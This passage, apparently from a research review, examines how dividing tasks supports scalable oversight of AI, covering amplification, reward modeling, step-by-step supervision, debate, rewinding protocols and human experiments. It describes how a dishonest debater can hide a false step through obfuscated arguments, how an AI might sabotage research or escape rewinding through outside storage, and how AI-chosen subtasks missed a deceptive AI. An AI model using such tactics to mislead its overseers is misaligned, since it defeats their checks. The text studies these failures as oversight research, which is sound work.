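Checking the pieces raises the chance of success much more than splitting the task does. If a reviewer catches 90% of faulty pieces, rejects no good ones, and sends rejected pieces back until a version passes, the chance that all sixteen one-hour pieces are right rises from 25% to about 87%, still assuming a constant hazard. Out of 1,000 first attempts, 917 are good and 83 are faulty. The reviewer catches about 75 of the faulty ones and accepts about 8, so roughly 0.9% of accepted pieces are faulty. The model has to make only about 17 attempts to produce sixteen accepted pieces.

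Correct pieces may still not fit together. If integration succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that the whole task succeeds is about 78%. Even a perfect check on the pieces could not raise that chance above 90%.

The reviewer could instead leave the task whole, check the result at the end, and send it back until it passes. The table compares the two approaches at different detection rates:

| Detection rate | Whole task | Sixteen pieces, before integration | Sixteen pieces, after integration |
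|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no check) | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| 90% | 77% | 87% | 78% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% | 89% |

If a reviewer catches 90% of faults, the undivided task comes out right 77% of the time, almost as often as the divided one. Splitting still saves a lot of work, because a failed attempt wastes one hour instead of sixteen. The whole task would take the model about three attempts on average, equivalent to 49 hours of human work, compared with about 17 hours for the pieces. But splitting improves reliability mainly if it helps the reviewer catch a larger share of faults. If a reviewer caught 90% of faults in one-hour pieces but only 50% in the whole, the divided task would come out right 78% of the time and the undivided task 40%.

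Splitting would look worse if the hazard fell as a task went on. If *k* were 0.6 and each piece behaved like a separate short task, the same 90% check would give a 71% chance that all sixteen pieces were correct, before counting integration errors, compared with 84% for the task done as a whole.

The check also relies on errors being independent, so that a model that gets a piece wrong will probably get it right next time. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks in every run. Suppose that 8.3% of pieces are ones the model always gets wrong. The reviewer would keep sending each of these back until a faulty version passed, which would take ten attempts on average. All sixteen pieces would then be right only 25% of the time, the same as with no check. A reviewer can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts and then giving the piece to a person or another model.

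### A million steps with a known division

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies an extreme form of splitting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution could usually manage five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero on larger stacks.

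Meyerson and colleagues assigned each move to a separate agent, which saw only what it needed for that move and passed the new position to the next agent. They recognised that this would not be enough by itself, because an agent that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. It has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right.

They therefore had several agents vote on each move. The system kept asking for answers to the same step until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other (this *k* has nothing to do with the hazard). It also threw away responses with warning signs such as a wrong format, because an agent that makes a mistake in the format may have made others in its reasoning. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

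*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A lead of four raises this to about 99%. In the experiment, the system solved the puzzle without any errors, and Meyerson and colleagues found relatively small models were good enough.

The experiment confirms that splitting and checking together can make an unreliable model reliable over a very long task. Splitting also made the checking possible, because agents can easily vote on one move, but two agents would almost never produce the same million-move solution. However, the vote replaced human judgement entirely. It works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so it would choose a wrong answer if most agents made the same mistake.

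The puzzle also didn't require much of an architect's job. Meyerson and colleagues assumed the steps were known beforehand, and describe finding a good division automatically as an open question. Integrating the finished moves only meant putting them in order. The agents' answers had to match exactly to count as votes for the same move, whereas two correct functions can look completely different.

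METR chooses tasks that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An architect could not list the pieces of such a task in advance.

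## How do scalable oversight proposals divide a task into pieces that can be checked?

In most scalable oversight proposals, a person or a model chooses one piece of a task, looks at the result and then chooses the next, much as an engineer does when debugging. The pieces seldom have to be listed in advance. Iterated amplification divides the work itself, as a software architect does, while recursive reward modeling and debate divide only the evaluation of the work.

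Suppose an AI has rewritten an online shop's payment system in 200,000 lines of code, and someone has to judge whether it is safe to release. The program has one serious fault. If the bank takes more than 30 seconds to confirm a payment, the shop sends the request again and the customer pays twice.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert and an AI model that answers questions. Training repeats four steps:

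1. The expert receives a hard question and asks the model a simpler subquestion.
2. The model answers, and the expert uses the answer to choose the next subquestion.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert combines the answers into a final one.
4. The model trains to give this final answer directly, without the subquestions.

The improved model then helps the expert with harder questions. At first the model answers at random, so it can only learn what the expert can answer alone. Once it has learned that, the expert can combine the model's simple answers to answer slightly harder questions. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the expert could do.

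The expert acts as architect by choosing the subquestions and as integrator by combining the answers, while copies of the model answer the subquestions. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate the expert in both roles and generates most of the training data.

For the shop, the expert might ask which parts of the code handle money, whether any of them store card numbers, and what happens when the bank is slow to reply. The expert can look at small parts of the program as needed instead of reading all of it. Combining the answers also takes value judgements, such as how much risk of a double charge is acceptable. But if the expert never asks about slow replies, the fault goes unnoticed and the model learns to rate such programs as safe.

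Nobody checks the model's subanswers separately, although the expert may notice that two of them conflict. After training, there are no subanswers to check, because the model answers the whole question in a single step and may reach its answer by a different method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a human, assisted by the model, also inspects the model during training.

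The key assumption behind amplification is that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues say the model can still learn from ten agents even if together they do only 10% better than one. Splitting a task therefore doesn't have to save time, so practitioners' reports about productivity are weak evidence for or against amplification. Splitting does have to improve the answers, and under the half-life model of AI errors, it wouldn't do so by itself. However, several copies at least have more time to think than one copy making a snap judgement.

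The experiments could not test this assumption on real work, because a hand-written program replaced the human and the five tasks were puzzles with a known way to divide them. In one puzzle, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. The program would divide 40 shuffles into two sets of 20. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to this program per puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Teaching a model how to divide a task may therefore take far less human effort than teaching it the answers, at least when the division is simple.

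### How small can the pieces be?

Amplification relies on factored cognition, the idea that people or models can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each handled by a person or model that sees little or nothing of the rest. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 equally able assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If each assistant has another 100, the 10,100 assistants can put in about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody has more than 15 minutes to understand their part.

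The hypothesis is that complex thinking in general can be done in pieces, if people keep dividing a problem until every piece is self-contained. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a test in which each person has ten minutes to read the instructions, do their piece and write notes for the next person. One commenter on the report says such short pieces are practical because a model needs many examples to imitate, and it is much easier to collect many examples of what people do in ten minutes than of what they do in ten years.

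A piece of a physics problem is self-contained if someone could solve it without knowing it had anything to do with physics. Programmers usually know what product they are working on, even when their modules have low coupling. In the shop's code, "does this function create a new order number each time it runs?" is a self-contained question. "Is it safe to send the payment request again?" is not self-contained, because the answer depends on how the bank handles repeated requests.

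### Recursive reward modeling

In reward modeling, a user rates an AI agent's results, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to get high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extends this to work that the user cannot rate alone. The user first trains an agent on a simple task, then uses that agent to help rate the work of a more capable one, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The agent still writes the whole novel. The user divides only the evaluation, and combines the assistants' findings into a rating.

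In the shop example, one agent would write the whole payment system. Agents that the user had trained earlier might trace where money moves, look for security holes and summarise the test results. These checks don't have to follow the boundaries between modules. To find out whether a customer can pay twice, a reviewer has to read both the code that communicates with the bank and the code that creates orders, even if different programmers wrote them.

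The method assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues recognise an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer can be as hard as finding it. "Is this program safe to release?" is one such question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to come up with.

The divided evaluation also has to be exhaustive. If it leaves out some aspect of the work, the new agent may handle that aspect in any way. Suppose the user rates the payment system on security, speed and the share of orders that go through, but not on double charges. Resending slow requests raises the share of orders that go through, so training would favour it even though it can charge customers twice. Gaps in an evaluation are harder to notice than gaps in the work, because a forgotten question leaves nothing visibly missing.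 When an architect forgets a module, the program lacks a feature and somebody complains.

Leike and colleagues propose that one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. This should help when the second agent can recognise an omission, but the second agent could miss the same things as the first.

Leike and colleagues' argument for trusting a long series of agents resembles mathematical induction, in which a statement holds for every number because it holds for the first one and always carries over to the next. The user can judge the first agent's work directly. If help from a trustworthy agent always leads to a trustworthy next agent, every agent in the series is trustworthy. Real agents make mistakes, however, so the argument holds only if there is also a limit on how much the errors grow, and the researchers leave open whether such a limit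 exists.

The induction works only if inherited errors shrink from one round of training to the next. Suppose that each round adds an error of 2 percentage points and passes on the previous agent's error multiplied by *c*. If *c* is 0.5, each round halves the inherited error, so the fifth agent's total error is 3.9% and later agents' errors stay below 4%. If *c* is 1.5, the inherited error grows each round, and the fifth agent's total error is already 26%. Leike and colleagues suggest ways to make inherited errors shrink, such as using several agents at once or training agents to look for mistakes.

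### Checking each step of the reasoning

Another way to divide evaluation is by the steps the AI wrote down. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on a complete attempt, from process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid step, so outcome supervision would reward it but process supervision would not.

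The model writes the whole solution and determines where each step ends and the next begins. A person, or a reward model trained for the purpose, evaluates the steps. The steps don't need to be combined afterward because they already form a single solution.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final result, using mathematics problems. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model, labeled them with a large reward model, and trained new reward models that differed only in the kind of feedback. Feedback on steps worked significantly better at every amount of data. The comparison was limited to mathematics, where the rules for a valid step are unusually clear, and a model rather than people supplied the labels.

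An overseer can also label only every *k*th step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision. If *k* is at least the length of the solution, the overseer is left with only outcome supervision. The pieces for checking can therefore be larger than the pieces in which the AI worked. But someone still has to label a share of the steps, which soon becomes a lot of work for long tasks.

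### Debate

Debate tries to avoid this problem by having an opponent choose what the judge looks at. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

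In the shop example, one AI defends the payment system and another attacks it. The attacker claims that a customer can pay twice if the bank is slow. The defender replies that the bank ignores repeated requests with the same order number. The attacker answers that the shop creates a new order number every time it sends a request, and quotes the line of code that does so. The judge now has to read one line instead of 200,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, which ends with the judge looking up which version of a software library is in use.

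Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If the debaters keep halving a calculation of about a million steps and follow only the disputed half, they reach a single step after 20 rounds. The judge never looks at the rest of the calculation, and the only reason to trust it is that an opponent with an incentive to attack it chose to attack something else.

Debate differs from amplification mainly in where the answers to subquestions come from. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues point out, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate an agent trained to defend its side answers them.

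Irving and colleagues compare debate to results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class is widely believed to be much larger than the class of problems whose solutions the judge could check directly.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When two agents took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The experiment involved neither language nor a human judge, so it is only weak evidence about debates over software.

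Even reliable debates would not establish that an AI is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The AI would have to become good at debate, become mostly honest as a result, and stay honest in use, and its work would have to tolerate some errors. The last condition may be hard to meet for a payment system.

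### When nobody can find the faulty step

A debater can lead the judge to a fault only if it knows where the fault is. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as using a vague term and later picking whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy later. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the wrong step.

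They illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factors below some value *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can split whichever range the honest debater examines into two smaller ranges and make the same claims about those.

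The trick also works on false claims in general. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of the two is false. Dividing both in the same way gives four statements, and 20 rounds give 1,048,576, of which still only one is false. If the debaters can only guess which branch to follow, a judge who examines one final statement will find the false one about once in a million debates, even if the judge can always recognize a false statement.

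The judge can't reject an argument whenever an opponent says it is faulty without showing where, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about them. For each of two honest arguments about physics, the debaters wrote down around 30 claims and had still laid out less than half of the argument. Their largest disagreement about any final claim was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

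A software team may be able to run a test that these judges could not. Suppose neither AI can find the double-charging fault, but a simulation of a million orders shows that customers paid more than their orders were worth. An engineer could block the release on that evidence alone. The debate fails only if no such test exists or the judge cannot tell what the result means.

Barnes and Christiano expect amplification to have the same problem. An expert may choose subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the resulting wrong answer may look like a right one unless somebody examines the whole tree. They conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to check completely, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. If at least 5% of the steps in a false argument are wrong, checking 60 random steps will find at least one wrong step about 95% of the time.

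### Asking for probabilities instead of the fault

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For a program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

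Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, still follows one branch but changes the critic's job. The prover divides its claim into subclaims. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low and divides it further. In the last round, a human judges a small claim. The prover scores by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

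Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that they aren't all true. The prover will probably pick a true one, but the estimate for it is only ten percentage points off. If the prover hides the fault among ten further subclaims, the next estimate will be only about one percentage point off, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

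Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can, on average, defend itself in this way. Each additional subclaim in a round multiplies the estimator's work by roughly eight, so a round can include only a few. An honest prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim it may have to defend, and human judgement must be right about the small claims at the end.

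The most restrictive assumption is stability. A conclusion has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* × *ε*. A lower *ρ* is better. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so *ρ* is 4.

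Long calculations in which every step matters do badly by this standard. When the debaters halve such a calculation, either half can ruin the result, so *ρ* is 2 at each division. That looks better than the drug example, but it applies again in every round. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least

1 / *ρ*^(*d* + 1),

where *d* is the number of times the debaters divide the claim. For a million steps, *d* is 20 and the guaranteed score is about one two-millionth, so small that it would be hard to detect in training. A payment system in which one wrong line can charge customers twice seems to be a case of this kind.

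Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could make the case for a program more stable by supplying many tests, so that the conclusion does not depend on any single one. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the program even if it is correct. The protocol therefore needs stability to approve correct programs, but not to protect against false arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this error.

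### Rewinding the AI

Debate also assumes that one of the two AIs argues for the truth, which may be false if both are untrustworthy. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that needs only one AI and does not assume that the AI is honest. Like Barnes and Christiano's copies of debaters, the protocol relies on people being able to save an AI model's state and restore it later.

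The task must be a fixed procedure that combines many small judgements, such as a person's answers to thousands of narrow questions. The AI runs the whole procedure and records what it says each judgement would be. The verifier, a person or a weaker AI, asks the AI for a few randomly chosen entries and compares them with real judgements. A mathematical check confirms that the final result follows from the record. Before every question, the verifier restores the AI to its state just after it completed the record, so it has no memory of the other questions and can't adapt its answers to them.

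A small sample is enough only if the procedure is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the judgements is wrong. A false result must then depend on many false judgements, so the verifier will probably find one. Barnes and Christiano set the same condition for trusting a long argument, but the protocol also prevents the AI from changing its answers to suit the questions.

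Guan and colleagues tried the protocol with a digit classifier like the one in the first debate experiment. The largest procedure took a majority vote over about 67 million partial views of an image. The verifier typically had to obtain only 80 of these judgements itself, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The AI's side needed about 60 times as much computing time as running the procedure.

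Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a majority vote just as well from a random sample, without the AI. The protocol should be more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but they have not tested this. It also fails if the AI can store information that rewinding does not erase, as a coding agent could if it had access to outside files or the internet.

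Rewinding would not help much with the shop either. If the program has 10,000 functions and one faulty function makes it unsafe, the procedure is not robust, and the verifier would have to check nearly all the functions to be confident that the program is safe.

### Do the roles match those in software?

Amplification is the proposal most like a software team, but it has no separate tester. The other proposals have a checker, but most do not divide the work.

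| Proposal | Architect | Coder | Tester | Integrator | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Human expert, later mostly a model that imitates them | Copies of the model | Nobody separately | Human expert or the imitating model | The finished model answers whole questions, leaving no pieces to inspect |
| Factored cognition | Whoever receives the question | Helpers with a few minutes each | Nobody, unless checking is itself a piece | Whoever asked the helpers | Helpers may not know what their work is for |
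| Recursive reward modeling | User, who divides the evaluation | The new agent, which does the whole task | User and earlier agents | User, who combines findings into a rating | The pieces are questions about the work |
| Step-by-step supervision | The model | The same model | Person or reward model | Nobody | The coder decides where the pieces begin and end |
| Debate | The debaters | The defending AI | The opposing AI, then a human judge | Nobody | The judge sees only one branch |
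| Prover-estimator debate | Prover | Prover | Estimator, then human judgement | A fixed rule | The tester can reject work without finding the fault |
| Rewinding | Whoever designs the procedure | The AI | Verifier, on a random sample | The procedure | A few faulty pieces must not matter |

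## What happened when people and models tried to work or judge in small pieces?

The earliest experiments used people as stand-ins for AI models. People who programmed in ten-minute turns solved few problems. People who judged arguments one step at a time picked out some of the false ones, but they often overlooked missing evidence. In later experiments, an AI divided the task, and people tended to miss whatever its questions did not cover.

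### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought ran its relay test from September to November 2018, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In the relay, players passed on their notes and code every ten minutes until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

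In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They worked for 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a single problem. One line of their code set a value for a number's first digit to "false" when it should have been "true", and the bug was still there when the last player finished. The program had become so large and complex that it was difficult to find one bad line in ten minutes.

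The low success rate is partly due to a lack of time. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems is an average of 72 minutes each. One person working alone might have needed that long, and Ought had expected the relay to be substantially slower. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes each. On another unsolved problem, the players' answer was off by only one hundred-millionth.

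Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone, but it did not run a controlled comparison. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so a failure might have had nothing to do with dividing the work. Players also needed several turns to learn to prepare the work for the next person instead of trying to make as much progress as possible themselves. Most of them were strangers, so they could not be confident that the code they inherited was sound.

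One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no next step. Reading it could take the whole ten-minute turn. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

A relay is a weak test of factored cognition because it doesn't break the problem into a tree of self-contained subquestions, as amplification does. Each player inherits all the earlier players' work, has to figure out which parts matter, and can't ask those players what they meant.

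Ought also tried trees, using software called Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups finished only a few of the questions, but Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Because the time limits made people frantic, Ought came to prefer limits on how much they could read and write, for example 400 characters.

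*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) includes a comparison that Ought's relay lacked, between a relay and a single worker who remembers everything. AI agents explore artificial worlds whose rules they must discover. A single agent plays eight times with full memory, while in a relay of eight agents, each plays once and inherits only a 300-character note. The eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent had done after four rounds. Depending on the model, the note lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from its history.

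The researchers could state the whole rule of one of these worlds in 261 characters, so the notes were not necessarily too short. An agent that has worked out the rule can pass it on, but one that has only partly done so loses much of what it has learned. This would be a serious problem for debugging, where much of what a programmer knows halfway through is a vague suspicion.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

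In 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

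The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, and others saw the main claim with its subclaims. They estimated how likely the claim was to be true given that evidence. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, which it calls claim trees, using 2,722 judgements. It tested each tree at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim and did no better than chance. At depth 1, they also saw quotations. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims with their own quotations.

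At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. The researchers therefore had to choose which estimate to use, from the lowest to the highest, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. The table shows how these choices affected precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) and recall (the share of true claims that were accepted) at depth 2.

| Estimate used | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall |
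|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With the settings in the top row, the procedure caught 24 of the 25 false claims (96%) but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.80. Someone choosing in advance might well have picked the median or the 25th percentile. The sample is also very small, since the procedure accepted only 11 claims, 10 of them true. Even if Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, that result would be compatible with a precision anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

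It is also unclear whether dividing the argument further helped. With the best settings for depth 1, the procedure accepted nine true claims and two false ones, compared with ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. Ought does not treat this as evidence of a difference.

With the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, Ought counted nine false claims that got through, a detection rate of only 64%. In eight of the nine cases, judges had failed to notice that some of the evidence was missing. (A count of nine would make the precision 0.57, slightly lower than the published 0.60.)

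One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show that something is absent from the rest of the review.

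Other quotations were misleading out of context. A reviewer had called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. Several remarks elsewhere in the review suggested they were older, but these were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. A judge with the whole review would have had little trouble judging the claim.

Ought hoped that deeper trees would make each step simpler and the results more accurate. But if every step has to pass, a tree with more steps also has more chances to fail. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and with the best settings the procedure accepted 42% of the true claims. If all the steps in those trees were sound and the mistakes were independent, it approved about 81% of sound steps. A depth-5 tree that branched in the same way would have about 150 steps. To accept the same share of true claims,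 the procedure would have to approve 99.4% of sound steps, so each step would have to be much easier to judge.

The claims may also have been unusually suitable. Ought's own employees chose them and built the trees, and were told to pick claims that depth-2 trees could support well.

### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI divided both the summarising of books and the judging of the summaries into smaller tasks. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A simple program therefore cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of these summaries, and continued until there was one summary of the whole book.

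To train the model, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two AI-written ones. They compared each summary only with the text the model had just been given, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but human summaries were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

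The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any individual piece, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A person comparing the summary with the same passage could easily have approved it. At the next level, the proposal would have been part of the source text, so a summary that repeated it would have looked accurate.

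Some information gets lost even if every piece is right. For example, small details throughout a novel may show two characters falling in love, but if each is too minor to include in a chapter summary, the summary of the whole book will leave out the romance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a fundamental limit of task decomposition. Dividing the work did make some mistakes easier to trace, because a reader who doubted a fact could follow it through the summaries to the original passage.

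*FABLES* (2024) applied the method to 26 books with newer models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements. They gave the model relevant parts of the original text along with the summaries it was merging, which consistently improved the results on legal documents and stories.

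*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether AI models can find errors in summaries of text up to about 100,000 tokens long, nearly 50 times GPT-3's limit. Finding these errors requires comparisons across chapters, not just checks of individual facts against nearby text. AI models can now read a novel without someone first cutting it into short sections. But a person without time to read the novel still needs a way to judge the summary, and the local comparisons that OpenAI used in 2021 would miss such errors.

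### When an AI chooses the questions

In OpenAI's experiment, a fixed program divided the books. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and let the model divide them. It split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. If its confidence in an answer was below 80%, it passed that subtask to a person. It then combined all the answers.

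The results varied greatly by question type. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but fell by 41.7 points on difficult science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human judgement, since the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people.

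The experiment also included three tests of spotting deception, and accuracy on those did not change. The model created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every subtask correctly without learning anything about the deception.

In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the AI had to explain how each subtask related to the purpose of the review. Across all methods, 416 people judged 3,957 items, and the researchers used the most common answer from each group of three. With subtasks from Google's Gemini, the groups' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the items Gemini itself got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

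For oversight, that drop matters more than the small overall gain, because it occurred in the cases where the AI needs correcting. One likely reason is that the AI had already filled in most of the answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer. Dividing a task does not guarantee that people will think independently about the pieces. The researchers describe their comparison as observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop.

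### Dividing the requirements instead of the code

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026) uses subtasks to find out what people want. Someone who wants a website starts with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". An AI turns this into a tree of topics and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the AI summarises their preferences and adjusts the remaining questions. It then writes a requirements document for a coding agent.

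To test this, the researchers used AI to write detailed requirements documents for 37 test cases based on real websites. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then played a non-expert user who wanted what the document described. Another AI judged what share of the hidden requirements appeared in the final document. The table compares the question tree with free-form dialogue and with coding tools that wrote the document without asking any questions.

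| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form dialogue | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free-form dialogue to 0.554. Free-form dialogue did worse than asking no questions at all. The improvement is 19% over Gemini CLI and 3.5% over Claude Code, even though Claude Code had only the short request to work from. The 54% also depends on how the researchers combined the scores for the document's five parts. A plain average would rise from 0.403 to 0.528, or 31%.

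The websites themselves showed a larger difference. When Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents, an AI judge found that they met 65.6% of the requirements with the question tree and 33.8% without any questions.

The simulated user had a big advantage over real people because it had a complete description of what it wanted. Someone who wants an online shop may not have thought about whether customers should be able to buy without an account. The only test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten cases, though the documents did improve as this person answered more questions.

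This approach makes good use of what people know. A shop owner who can't program can still decide whether to ship orders abroad. But a requirements document does not show whether the finished code meets those requirements, and the researchers leave supervising the code to future work. Like recursive reward modeling, the method cannot protect people from anything nobody thought to ask about, such as slow bank payments. The researchers also warn that an early misunderstanding may grow as later questions build on it.

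### Do most problems divide?

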